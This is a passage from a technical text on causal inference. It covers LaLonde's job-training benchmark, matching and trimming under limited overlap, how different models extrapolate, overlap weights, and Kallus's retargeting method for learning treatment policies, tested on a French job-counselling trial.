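The National Supported Work Demonstration gave work experience to people who had great difficulty finding jobs: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high school dropouts. Trainees had a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, working in small crews with a counsellor. The programme chose them at random from the qualified applicants, so the earnings of those it turned away provide an estimate of what the trainees would have earned without it. In 1978, after the programme, the 297 men in LaLonde's treated group earned $5,976 on average and the 425 male controls earned $5,090, in 1982 dollars, so the estimated effect of training was $886.

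LaLonde drew his replacement controls from two national surveys. The Current Population Survey (CPS) was matched to Social Security earnings records, and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) follows the same households from year to year. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) gives the averages for each group of men.

| | Trainees | Trial controls | CPS men | PSID men |
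|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24.6 | 24.5 | 33.2 | 34.9 |
| Years of school | 10.4 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| High school dropouts | 73% | 81% | 30% | 31% |
| Married | 17% | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| Earnings in 1975 | $3,070 | $3,030 | $13,650 | $19,060 |
| Number of men | 297 | 425 | 15,922 | 2,490 |

The trainees and trial controls were nearly identical. The survey men were about ten years older and far more likely to be married, and they earned four to six times as much before the programme began.

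To estimate the effect of training on the trainees, an analyst needs untreated men who resemble each trainee. This means the propensity e(x) must be below 1 wherever there are trainees, but it may be 0 elsewhere. Thousands of survey men resemble no trainee. They do no harm in principle, but they may in practice, depending on how the analyst uses them.

LaLonde used them in linear regressions, as econometricians of the time normally did. The table shows six of his methods' estimates of the effect of training on men's 1978 earnings.

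| Method | Trial controls | CPS men | PSID men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Adjusting for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Comparing growth in earnings since 1975 | $847 | $1,714 | $425 |
| Comparing growth, adjusting for age | $856 | $195 | −$749 |
| Adjusting for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race | $802 | −$1,102 | −$2,119 |
| Adjusting for everything recorded | $662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

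The methods gave similar estimates when they used the trial's own controls, but most made a helpful programme look harmful when they used men from the surveys instead. These misleading estimates also appeared precise. The estimate of −$4,416 had a standard error of only $557, so its 95 per cent interval ran from about −$5,500 to −$3,300.

Estimates that compared growth in earnings came closest to the trial's result, but LaLonde doubts that an econometrician without the trial would have reported them. The trainees were young, and young men's earnings tend to rise. Male participants' average earnings had also fallen from $2,860 two years before training to $1,472 the year before, so they would probably have recovered somewhat without it.

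Estimates remained unreliable even when the survey comparison groups were chosen to resemble the trainees. One of LaLonde's smaller groups contained 305 CPS men who were out of work in 1976 and had been below the poverty line in 1975. Estimates using this group ranged from −$1,637 to $1,466 depending on the method, and the survey data gave no good reason to prefer one method over another. Among the women, a group of 118 PSID respondents closely matched the trial controls in their characteristics and 1975 earnings and passed the usual specification tests, yet the estimated effect was about $2,100 too high. Calónico and Smith (2015), in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*, see a flaw in how LaLonde formed this group. He kept only women who were not working when interviewed in 1976, and because random assignment began that January, he was partly selecting on the outcome.

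LaLonde warned policymakers that evaluations without random assignment might contain "large and unknown biases resulting from specification errors". He noted that officials had tentatively decided to use random assignment at some sites of a later federal training programme.

### How models extrapolate

His regressions could have failed because the trainees differed from the survey men in ways nobody recorded, but they could also have failed even if unconfoundedness held. Calónico and Smith explain that the many survey men who look nothing like a trainee can largely determine the coefficients of a linear model. A line that fits those men well may fit badly among the much poorer men whose earnings the analyst needs to predict.

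An invented example with one covariate shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose the average outcome without treatment is x², where higher is better, and the untreated people in the records are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. Some treated people have x = 2, and their outcomes average 3. Without treatment they would have averaged 4, so treatment lowers their average outcome by 1. The analyst can calculate the 3 from the records, but has to predict the 4 from untreated people whose x is at most 1.

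The least-squares line through the untreated outcomes is x − 1/6. It explains 94 per cent of their variance, and its error is at most 0.17 for x between 0 and 1. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, so treatment appears to help by 1.17. The table shows the different errors that other models make.

| Model of the untreated outcome | Prediction at x = 2 | Apparent effect of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | −1 |
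| Straight line | 1.83 | +1.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | about 1 | about +2 |
| Random forest | slightly below 1 | slightly above +2 |
| Gaussian process that has returned to a prior mean of 0 | 0 | +3 |
| ReLU network that keeps the slope it had at x = 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 4 | −1 |

A linear model keeps the same slope at any distance from the data. A nearest-neighbour model copies the outcome of the closest record, so it predicts about 1 for everyone beyond x = 1. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the range of x into intervals and predicts the average outcome within each interval. Everyone beyond the last dividing point falls into the outermost interval, so the forest gives the same prediction at x = 2 as at x = 200.

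Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the recorded outcomes, with more weight on closer records. Its prediction cannot exceed the highest recorded outcome, and a wide kernel pulls it lower by including distant records. A Gaussian process also gives closer records more influence, but it combines them with a prior guess about the curve. Far from the data, the records lose their influence and the prediction returns to the prior guess.

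A ReLU network, a common type of neural network, is flexible within its training data but becomes nearly linear outside it. Its units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so it computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Such a function must eventually become linear in any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, this happens quickly once the input leaves the range of the training data. These networks can therefore match only functions that are nearly linear there along directions from the origin. In the example, a network that had learned the curve well might continue with the slope of x² at x = 1, which is 2. It would then predict 3, and the treatment would appear to make no difference.

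The quadratic model succeeds because the analyst happened to choose the right family of curves. A broader family that includes the right curve is less reliable, because small errors grow rapidly outside the data. Suppose there are 100 untreated records, and each outcome has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is about 0.015 for both quadratic and cubic models in the middle of the data, but at x = 2 it is about 0.3 for the quadratic and 1.7 for the cubic. The cubic model would wrongly show treatment as better in more than a quarter of samples.

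The straight line's prediction would look much more certain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.70 to 1.96 at x = 2. The interval would be this narrow because it allows for noise but not for the possibility that the relationship curves.

The records are not enough to tell which model is right. If the untreated outcome followed x² up to x = 1 and then stayed at 1, the records would be the same, but the nearest-neighbour prediction would be correct and treatment would help by 2. A doubly robust estimator does not solve the problem either, because its correction needs untreated people near x = 2 and there are none.

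### Matching and the dispute over it

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed LaLonde's data using methods that avoid much of this extrapolation. They estimated each man's propensity to be a trainee rather than a survey respondent, then compared trainees with survey men who had similar propensities. They gave no weight to survey men who had no counterpart among the trainees.

Dehejia and Wahba also changed the sample. They wanted two years of earnings from before the programme, because trainees' earnings often dip just before they enrol, so a single year may mislead. This left 185 trainees and 260 controls. According to Calónico and Smith, they kept men who had earned nothing in the second year before random assignment, but kept men with earnings in that year only if they were assigned between January and April 1976. The new group was poorer than the original, with average earnings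 of $1,530 in 1975, and the trial's estimate of the programme's effect rose from $886 to $1,794. Matching came close to this new benchmark with either survey.

Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that this success was fragile, because matching estimates changed greatly with the sample and with the variables in the propensity model. The method that performed best in their tests matched people and then compared their earnings growth, which removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. They concluded that matching was potentially useful but not a general solution.

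In *Practical propensity score matching*, Dehejia (2005) replied that Smith and Todd had applied propensity models built for one sample to other samples, where the models did not balance the covariates. He built a new model for each combination of trainee group and survey. The table compares the matching estimates from these models with those he got using models built for other samples. The 108 trainees are a subset that Smith and Todd took from the 185.

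| Trainees | Trial | CPS, own model | CPS, borrowed models | PSID, own model | PSID, borrowed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 297 | $886 | $880 | −$1,419 and −$473 | $863 | −$37 and $247 |
| 185 | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,283 and $1,867 | $1,869 | $1,313 and $1,991 |
| 108 | $2,717 | $2,705 | −$77 and $184 | $2,711 | $417 and $1,494 |

With its own model, matching reproduced the trial's result in all six cases. Some of that agreement must be luck. The $880 estimate had a standard error of $817, so even an unbiased method would rarely come within $6 of the benchmark.

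Dehejia puts more weight on the borrowed models. The estimates stayed reasonably close together in the group of 185, but in the other groups every estimate fell, by about $600 to $2,800. He argues that a careful analyst with no trial to consult would have trusted the method only in the group of 185, where it deserved trust. This check can reveal dependence on the propensity model, but not an unrecorded difference between trainees and survey men that biases every version of the estimate in the same direction.

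### Whom trimming leaves out

Trimming discards people by an explicit rule, whereas matching does so implicitly. Dehejia and Wahba dropped men in the survey whose propensity was below the lowest among the trainees. They kept every trainee, so the estimate still described the effect on all of them. According to Imbens and Xu, Crump and colleagues proposed a more aggressive approach in 2009. They looked for the group whose average effect an analyst could estimate most precisely, and recommended dropping everyone with a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9.

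A short calculation shows why such a rule improves precision. Suppose outcomes have noise variance σ² in both treatment groups. Among n people with the same covariates, about n × e are treated and n × (1 − e) are untreated, so the difference between their averages has variance

σ²/(n e) + σ²/(n(1 − e)) = (σ²/n) × g, where g = 1/(e(1 − e))

The factor g is 4 at a propensity of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01. Now suppose the analyst keeps a share P of all n people, and the average of g among those kept is G. The variance of their average effect is

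(σ²/n) × G/P

Keeping more people raises P, which lowers the variance, but keeping people with extreme propensities also raises G, which increases it. Adding a small group lowers the variance only if the group's g is less than twice G. The best cut-off therefore depends on the data, and 0.1 is a rule of thumb that is optimal when G is about 5.6.

At the invented hospital from earlier, g is 51 for mild patients, 4 for moderate ones and 21 for severe ones. The rule keeps only the 300 moderate patients. In units of σ²/n, the variance falls from 30.9 to 13.3, so the standard error is about a third smaller even though fewer than a third of the patients remain.

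But the estimate now answers a different question. Among moderate patients, the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher with the drug. In the full records it is ten points lower with the drug among mild patients and thirty points higher among severe ones. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs to know about both groups, and trimming has removed both. If the analyst fits an outcome model to the remaining patients, the model will still produce predictions for mild and severe ones, but these will be extrapolations. (A related approach keeps these people but gives them less influence on the learned rule.)

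In the job-training data, applying the 0.1 rule to the 185 trainees and the 15,922 men surveyed in the CPS together would drop nearly all the CPS men, because the average propensity is only 1.1 per cent. Imbens and Xu therefore added the trial's controls to the sample and estimated each man's probability of belonging to the trial rather than the survey. They dropped men with extreme probabilities, estimated the propensities again, and paired each remaining trainee with one survey man. In the CPS version, this removed 21 trainees and left 164 matched pairs.

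Removing so many survey men reduces precision only moderately. If the groups were comparable, the standard error would be proportional to √(1/N₁ + 1/N₀), where N₁ is the number of trainees and N₀ the number of controls. Cutting the controls from 15,922 to 185 raises it by only about 40 per cent, because most of the standard error already came from the small number of trainees.

### The average effect before and after trimming

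Imbens and Xu compared the 185 trainees with the men in each survey, using ten estimators and the same ten covariates. The estimators included linear regression, random forests, matching, inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust methods that fit both the outcome and propensity models with machine learning. Before adjustment, the trainees earned on average $8,497 less in 1978 than the men in the CPS and $15,204 less than those in the PSID.

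With the CPS, every method that adjusted for covariates gave a positive estimate. Nearest-neighbour matching came closest to the trial's $1,794, and a doubly robust method based on random forests was also close. After trimming, the estimates moved closer together and centred on the new benchmark of $1,911. Even the raw difference, $1,483, was now similar in size to the benchmark. The intervals became slightly wider.

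The benchmark changed because the trimmed sample contained different people. Imbens and Xu calculated the new benchmark, $1,911, from the trainees and trial controls who remained, which they could do only because they had the trial data. An analyst with only survey data would know that trimming had changed the group, but not how much the average effect differed between the old group and the new one.

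The PSID results were weaker. In the full sample, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420, so an analyst could have reported almost no effect or a large one. The doubly robust forest came closest to the trial's $1,794. After trimming, the trial's estimate for the remaining people fell to $306, which was not significantly different from zero. The estimates with survey controls were all negative, though they agreed with one another better than before. The standard errors were large, so the gap from the trial's estimate could be due to chance, but the agreement among methods was not enough to show that they were right.

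These results support the limited claim that trimming makes the answer depend less on which model the analyst chooses, as one would expect if the models had differed mainly in how they extrapolated. Imbens and Xu suspect that the CPS results in particular gave researchers "a false sense of confidence" in modern methods. Among the samples they examined, the one combining the 185 trainees with CPS controls appears to reproduce the trial unusually well.

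### The effects on individual trainees

Deciding who should receive training requires estimates of how its effect varies between people, as well as the average effect. Imbens and Xu used a causal forest, a version of the random forest that estimates treatment effects among similar people, to estimate the average effect for people with each trainee's covariates. They did this once with the trial's controls as the comparison group and once with the survey men.

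| Controls | Lowest estimated effect | Highest estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, all trainees | −$236 | $3,817 |
| CPS, all trainees | −$5,667 | $7,102 |
| Trial, after CPS trimming | −$218 | $4,324 |
| CPS, after trimming | −$2,877 | $5,758 |
| PSID, all trainees | −$8,422 | $4,870 |
| PSID, after trimming | −$5,088 | $1,571 |

With CPS controls and no trimming, the range of estimated effects across trainees was three times as wide as in the trial. More than a quarter of trainees had negative estimates, some of them thousands of dollars below zero, whereas no estimate from the trial was below −$236. Yet a doubly robust estimate of the average effect for the same people closely matched the trial.

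The trial's individual estimates are not exact either. They come from a few hundred people, and Imbens and Xu do not show how uncertain they are. But the trial and CPS estimates describe the same trainees, and in the full sample they disagreed sharply person by person. After trimming, they roughly agreed, although the CPS estimates still covered almost twice the range of the trial estimates. This suggests that poor overlap caused a good part of the disagreement.

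If an official used the untrimmed CPS estimates to offer training only to people with a positive predicted effect, the rule would turn away more than a quarter of those who had taken part. According to the trial's estimates, most of the people turned away would have gained from training or lost little. If they would have gained the trial's average of $1,794, excluding a quarter of applicants would reduce average earnings across all applicants by about $450 that year. If places were limited, an official might instead give them to the people with the highest predicted gains, some of which are far above anything in the trial.

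An accurate average can hide such errors because positive and negative errors cancel. If τ(x) is the true effect at covariates x and τ̂(x) is the estimate, the average is right when the errors τ̂(x) − τ(x) average to zero over the trainees, however large they are individually. But compared with the best rule, a policy based on the sign of τ̂(x) loses the size of the true effect, |τ(x)|, for each person whose estimated effect has the wrong sign, and these losses add up instead of canceling.

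Estimates of individual effects can be badly wrong even when their average is right. Suppose, for simplicity, that training raises everybody's earnings by $1,794, and that the individual estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $2,660. The average estimate is then correct, but a quarter of the individual estimates are negative, wrongly implying that training lowers those people's earnings.

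| Policy | Predicted gain per person | Actual gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Train everybody | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Train those with a positive estimate | $2,191 | $1,346 |

According to the estimates, selecting whom to train should do better than training everybody by about $400 per person, but it actually does worse by about $450. The prediction is too high because the rule selects people whose effects are overestimated and excludes many whose effects are underestimated. Checking the average effect against a trial would not reveal the problem. An analyst would have to check the effects in the groups that the policy treats differently, or run a trial of the policy itself.

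In practice the official would also count the programme's cost, which LaLonde puts at about $6,800 for each male trainee, or $2,700 if the wages paid to trainees count as a transfer. A single year of earnings is too short a period to compare with that cost. But any such comparison requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size as well as its sign, and the individual estimates were wrong about both.

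### Placebo tests after trimming

Trimming can ensure that trainees and survey men have similar recorded covariates, but they may still differ in other ways, such as perseverance or local job market conditions. Imbens and Xu looked for such differences with a placebo test, which estimates a treatment's "effect" on something it could not have influenced. They used earnings in 1975, before the training. They removed 1975 earnings and employment from the covariates, trimmed the samples again on the remaining covariates, and applied the same estimators.

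With the trial's controls, the estimated effects on 1975 earnings were close to zero, as they should be, because nobody had received training yet. With survey controls, every estimator gave a large negative effect. Trimming made the estimates more stable but still significantly different from zero. The trainees had been earning much less than survey men who looked comparable on the remaining covariates.

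The placebo test could have failed for two reasons. Earnings and employment in 1975 may be the important confounders, in which case the main analysis could still be sound because it adjusts for both. Or the trainees may have differed in some unrecorded way that affected their earnings in both 1975 and 1978. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so its failure does not prove that the main CPS estimates are biased, but it leaves less reason to trust them than a successful test would have.

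LaLonde ran a similar test in 1986. After he adjusted for age, schooling and race, the male trainees' 1975 earnings were $4,654 below those of the CPS men and $7,624 below those of the PSID men, but differed from those of the trial controls by only $21. Imbens and Xu reanalysed his original sample of men and found that improving overlap brought most modern estimates into a fairly narrow range. Most of those estimates were negative, although the trial had found a gain of $886.

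Smith and Todd suggest two sources of lasting differences between the groups. The trainees and the survey men often lived in different places, and the trial and the surveys measured earnings differently. Matching people on age, schooling and past earnings removes neither difference. This explanation fits their finding that comparing growth in earnings worked best, since differences that stay constant over time cancel out.

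The evidence from the women in the programme is less clear. Calónico and Smith rebuilt the lost data on them and found that a linear regression adjusting for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race had a bias below $200 with both of the PSID groups they used. This surprised them because differences in location and measurement should have affected the women too. They note that women on long-term welfare typically have a smaller dip in earnings before training, and that their enrolment seems to depend less on unrecorded characteristics. But Imbens and Xu reanalysed the women's data and found that a placebo test on the number of children in 1975 did not support unconfoundedness, and that the individual effects again did not match the trial.

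For comparison, Imbens and Xu also examined a survey of people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, originally used to study how large prizes affect work. Winners of different amounts were not fully comparable, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. The placebo tests still strongly supported unconfoundedness. The survey recorded each player's earnings for six years before the win, and this history probably captured most of what influenced both the prize and later earnings. The job-training data included two years of prior earnings for the 185 trainees and only one for LaLonde's original 297.

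## Job counselling in France: learning from people whose treatment could have gone either way

An official who trains everyone with a positive estimated effect tends to select people whose estimates are too high. Choosing between whole policies has the same problem. Suppose an analyst has twenty policies with little support in the records, each truly worth 0.50. The estimates of their values are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.10, but the highest of the twenty averages about 0.69. Now add a well-supported policy worth 0.60, whose value the analyst knows almost exactly. About 97 per cent of the time, at least one of the twenty will have a higher estimate, and the analyst will choose a policy that is worse by 0.10.

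In practice the errors are not independent, because different policies treat many of the same people. If all twenty estimates rose and fell together, the analyst would make the wrong choice only 16 per cent of the time. Even with independent errors, four times as many records would halve the standard error and reduce the chance of a wrong choice to 37 per cent.

Kallus gives a general version of this argument for a finite list of policies that includes an overall best one. His upper limit on the chance of choosing a worse policy depends mainly on n × γ²/Ω and shrinks quickly as this quantity grows. Here n is the number of records, γ is the gap in value between the best policy and the next best, and Ω measures the noise in the estimates. An analyst who cannot collect more records can penalise uncertain policies, for example by ranking them on a lower confidence bound. Kallus instead reduces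 Ω by comparing the policies on a different population, where treated and untreated people are easier to compare. He calls this retargeting, and tried it on records from a French trial of job counselling.

### Why the best policy can stay the same

Retargeting multiplies each person's contribution to a policy's value by a positive weight w(x), with an average of 1:

V(π; w) = E[w(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(x, a)]

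Here μ(x, a) is the true average outcome at covariates x under treatment a. Changing the population normally changes the question, as trimming did with the job-training data. But the goal of policy learning is only to find the policy with the highest value, and that policy may be the same in both populations.

An overall best policy gives everyone the treatment with the highest average outcome for people with their x. Any other policy loses something wherever it assigns a worse treatment, and its total shortfall is the weighted average of these losses. Because the losses are never negative and the weights are positive, the shortfall is zero only if there are no losses. An overall best policy therefore ranks first whatever the weights, provided that the policy class contains one. If every policy in the class gives some people a worse treatment, the weights determine whose outcomes count for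 more in choosing among them.

Retargeting also achieves nothing if the class has no restrictions. The analyst would then choose the treatment separately at each x, and multiplying all the estimates at x by the same number does not change which is highest. The method helps when the class links decisions about different people. Suppose the analyst knows that a straight line through the covariates separates those who should get the treatment from those who should not. The analyst can then estimate the line from people in the middle, where overlap is good, and use it to decide for people at the edges, which means extrapolating the rule instead of the outcomes.

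The invented hospital from earlier shows the limit of this approach. Suppose its rule treats everyone above a severity cutoff, which can be set anywhere. Whether the rule should include mild patients depends only on the drug's effect on them, and the evidence for that effect comes from ten treated people, however the data are weighted.

### The weights for two treatments

With two treatments, the best weights have a simple form. Let π(x) be +1 if the policy treats people at x and −1 if it does not. Subtracting the value of tossing a coin for everybody does not affect the ranking of policies, and it leaves

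½ E[w(x) π(x) τ(x)]

where τ(x) is the effect of treatment at x. Suppose the outcomes have the same noise variance σ² for everyone. As in the earlier calculation for trimming, the variance of an estimate of τ(x) is proportional to 1/(e(x)(1 − e(x))). Adding up the noise over all x gives a variance of

(σ²/4n) × E[w(x)² / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))]

The policy has dropped out because the square of π(x) is always 1, so the same weights suit every policy that either treats or does not. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

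(E[w(x)])² ≤ E[w(x)² / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))] × E[e(x)(1 − e(x))]

The left side is 1, so the variance term is at least 1/E[e(x)(1 − e(x))]. It reaches this minimum when w(x) is proportional to e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is largest when the propensity e(x) is 0.5 and falls towards zero as e(x) approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose half the people in a population have a propensity of 0.5 and half have a propensity of 0.01. Without retargeting, the variance term is the average of 4 and 101, or 52.5. The best weights, 1.92 for the first half and 0.08 for the second, reduce it to 7.7. Without retargeting, the analyst would need almost seven times as many records to get the same reduction. In the example of the twenty policies, this reduction would lower the chance of a wrong choice from 97 per cent to 9 per cent if the gap in value stayed at 0.10. But the gap may change, because people with a propensity of 0.01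 now make up only 4 per cent of the weighted population. If the policies differ mainly in how they treat those people, the gap shrinks too.

This variance leaves out the chance variation in who is in the sample. Kallus omits that variation deliberately because it does not affect the choice of weights. If the analyst knew everyone's average outcome under both treatments, the best policy for the sample would be the same with any weights.

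If noise varies between people, the best weights are proportional to 1/(σ₁²(x)/e(x) + σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x))), where σ₁² and σ₀² are the noise variances with and without treatment. These weights also reduce the influence of people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

### Overlap weights

Statisticians were already using the weights e(x)(1 − e(x)) to estimate average effects. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. The method weights each person by the probability of the treatment they did not get, so a treated person counts as 1 − e(x) and an untreated person as e(x). This amounts to inverse propensity weighting in the retargeted population, since for a treated person e(x)(1 − e(x)) divided by e(x) is 1 − e(x).

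At the hospital, each of the ten treated mild patients now has a weight of 0.98 instead of 50. Their total weight is 9.8, the same as that of the 490 untreated mild patients. The effective sample size of the treated group rises from 39 to 187. Trimming to the moderate patients had cut the variance of the average effect from 30.9 to 13.3, in units of σ²/n. Overlap weights cut it to 10.6 without dropping any patients.

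Because overlap weights never exceed 1, they are also less sensitive to errors in small propensities. In the Kang–Schafer rerun, one respondent's inverse propensity weight came out as 17,068 instead of 38.7. The same respondent's overlap weight would have been 0.99994 instead of 0.974. Lu and colleagues cite simulations by Zhou and colleagues (2020) in which overlap weights gave less biased estimates and better interval coverage than inverse propensity weights when the propensity model was wrong.

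However, the weighted average effect describes a different group of patients. The drug raises recovery by 4 percentage points across all the hospital's patients, but by 9.9 points in the overlap-weighted population, where 80 per cent are moderate cases. Lu and colleagues recommend drawing up a table of the weighted covariates before looking at any outcomes, and publishing it so that readers can see whom the estimate describes. They treat a large difference between the two averages as a warning that overlap is poor or that the effect varies between people, and both are true at the hospital.

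Earlier work on treatment rules had also used the idea before Kallus. According to Lu and colleagues, a method that Wallace and Moodie published in 2015 for learning rules that adapt to a patient's changing condition uses overlap weights, although Wallace and Moodie did not describe it that way.

### Simulated treatment rules

Kallus first tested retargeting on simulated people with two covariates, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The treatment's effect was x₁ + x₂ + ¼, so the best rule was to treat everyone on one side of a straight line. The propensity was Φ(3.5x₁), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At this setting, a little over half the people had a propensity below 0.05 or above 0.95.

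He learned straight-line rules with several methods, including the direct method, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator, with and without retargeting. In some runs he gave the learner transformed covariates, so that the best boundary became a curve that no straight line could match. He also varied the people he tested the rules on. In one version, the test group came from the same population as the records. An inward shift moved the test group towards the centre, so that 31 per cent fell in the region with extreme propensities. An outward shift moved it towards the edges and raised that share to 78 per cent.

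When a straight line was the right shape, retargeting reduced regret roughly tenfold. It helped even after the outward shift, when most of the test population were people with very little weight in learning. One would expect this if the middle, where overlap is good, determines the line, and the line then applies everywhere.

When the right boundary was a curve, retargeting still helped when there was a moderate amount of data. In the largest samples, the regret of the retargeted doubly robust method stopped falling and the ordinary doubly robust method did slightly better, because more records reduce the noise but not the error from fitting the line to the wrong people. The other methods were noisier and still gained from retargeting at every sample size he tried.

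Kallus also tried a compromise that moves the weights part of the way back towards 1. With 2,000 records, full retargeting was best when the class was right, and the compromise brought only minimal gains when the class was wrong. He doubts that these gains justify the trouble of choosing how far to move the weights.

### The jobseekers

Kallus ran a test on real people using data from a trial that Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand published in 2014. The trial covered 43,977 unemployed people in France and had three arms: the standard public employment service, intensive counselling from a public agency, and a similar programme from a private one. Some people refused the counselling they were offered, so Kallus learned rules for who should be offered it. The rules could use a person's risk of long-term unemployment, education, experience, neighbourhood, type of job wanted and whether they wanted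 full-time work.

The outcome was 1 if someone found work within six months and 0 otherwise, minus a cost. Kallus set each arm's cost to the share of its members who found work. Offering everyone the same service then has a value of roughly zero, so a rule can do better only by matching people to services. These costs are artificial, so the results do not show whether the counselling was worth its price.

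A trial has good overlap, so he had to remove people to create limited overlap. In each of 1,440 repetitions, he drew 8,795 people for training and divided them into thirds using their experience, the type of job they wanted and their unemployment risk. In the first third, he removed each person in the standard arm with probability 1/4 and each person in the other two arms with probability 7/8. He used the lower probability for the private programme in the second third and for the public programme in the last. He then learned rules from the remaining people and evaluated them on the 35,182 people he had not drawn, using the trial's known assignment probabilities.

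The table shows the average value of the learned rules. Kallus labels the values "in 1000's" without explaining the unit further.

| Learning method | Without retargeting | With retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Doubly robust | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 2.09 | 2.65 |

Retargeting improved the doubly robust rules by 70 per cent and the weighted ones by 27 per cent. It did not improve the direct method's rules, which seem to have been slightly worse than offering everybody the same service. Kallus suspects that the outcome model fitted badly. Retargeting does not correct that, because it changes how much each person counts and not the predictions made for them. The poor fit may also explain why the doubly robust method did worse than weighting alone.

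The removals made the arms unbalanced, but not extremely so. In each third, a person in the favoured arm was six times as likely to stay as a person in another arm. If the three arms had started out equally large, the propensities would have been 75, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent in every third. The retargeting weights depend on the sum of 1/propensity over the three arms, so they would have been the same for everyone and could not have helped. The gains must therefore have come from the trial's unequal assignment probabilities or from variation in the fitted propensities. The gains show that retargeting can help with real covariates and outcomes, but they are weak evidence about records in which some people almost never receive a treatment.

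Kallus also chose the variables that determined the removals and included related information among the covariates, so there was no hidden confounding. He tested the rules on the same population from which he had drawn the training data. The standard errors, about 0.005, reflect only how much the average varies over repeated random splits of the same people, not the uncertainty about how the rules would work for other jobseekers.

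### A rule that suits the wrong people

The guarantee that retargeting leaves the best policy unchanged fails when the policy class does not contain an overall best policy. Suppose the community clinic from earlier, where 80 per cent of patients are mild, has its own records and the same prescribing habits as the hospital. It wants a single rule, either to treat everybody or to treat nobody. Treating everybody would lower its recovery rate by 5 percentage points, so it should treat nobody. But overlap weights reduce mild patients to 28 per cent of the weighted population and raise moderate ones to 68 per cent, which makes treating everybody appear to raise recovery by 5 points. Even with unlimited data, the clinic would choose the wrong rule and harm its mild patients.

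Kallus accepts that when the policy class is restricted, the learned policy depends on how past decision-makers assigned treatment. But he sees no special reason to favour the recorded population either, because analysts usually learn from one study, or from whichever records are complete, and apply the policy to a different population, often one they don't know in advance. He therefore thinks it "overly dogmatic" to insist on the best restricted policy for the recorded population, particularly when overlap is very bad and the class is only slightly wrong. He also suggests making the class more flexible. At the clinic, a rule that could depend on severity would remove the conflict, but the decision about mild patients would again rest on very little evidence.

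This reply weakens the case for the recorded population, but it does not show that a population with good overlap is a better stand-in for the new one. The new population may differ in the opposite direction, as the clinic does from the hospital. In *Rejoinder: Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2021), Mo, Qi and Liu assume that the class does not contain an overall best policy, and look for one that does well in the worst of many possible populations. They suspect that the two approaches have opposite effects, since retargeting gives less weight to people with noisy outcomes and a method related to theirs gives them more.

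### Where the boundary lies

Retargeting can also do harm when the class is right. Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, consider rules that treat everyone whose x is above a cut-off θ. If the best cut-off is θ*, the regret from a slightly different one is approximately

½ × w(θ*) f(θ*) τ′(θ*) × (θ − θ*)²

Here f is the density of x and τ′ is the slope of the treatment effect. If the weight at the best cut-off, θ*, is small, the value hardly changes as the cut-off moves away from θ*. A learner using the retargeted population can then barely distinguish the best cut-off from a worse one, even though the difference matters for the real population.

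They compared the two approaches in four simulations with 2,000 records each, repeated 5,000 times. The table gives the average regret in the original population.

| Conditions around the best cut-off | Without retargeting | With retargeting |
|---|---|---|
| Poor overlap | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Good overlap, very noisy outcomes | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| Good overlap, with poor overlap elsewhere | 0.053 | 0.006 |
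| Fair overlap | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The largest loss came from uneven noise, not limited overlap. In that simulation everyone had a propensity of 0.5, but the noise variance was a hundred times larger on the side of the scale that contained the cut-off, so the noise adjustment gave that side very little weight. The simpler weights e(x)(1 − e(x)) would have been equal for everyone and would have avoided this loss. In *Rejoinder: New Objectives for Policy Learning* (2020), Kallus agrees with two other discussants, Dukes and Vansteelandt, that the simpler weights are the practical choice. In his analysis of the jobseekers, he had used the version that assumes constant noise.

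Retargeting still does worse when the cut-off lies in a region of poor overlap. Kallus reran three of the four simulations and got similar results, with a regret in that case of 0.012 with retargeting and 0.005 without it. He replies that an analyst has no reason to expect in advance that the value will be flatter in the retargeted population than in the original one. In the case where retargeting did better, it was the original population that had too little weight at the cut-off.

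Li and colleagues suggest estimating the curvature from the data and choosing the weights accordingly. The best practical version of this method did nearly as well as ordinary learning when retargeting failed. But when retargeting succeeded, its regret was 0.047, far closer to ordinary learning's 0.053 than to retargeting's 0.006. Only a version given the true cut-off did well in every simulation. Kallus concludes that nobody yet has a reliable way to adapt.

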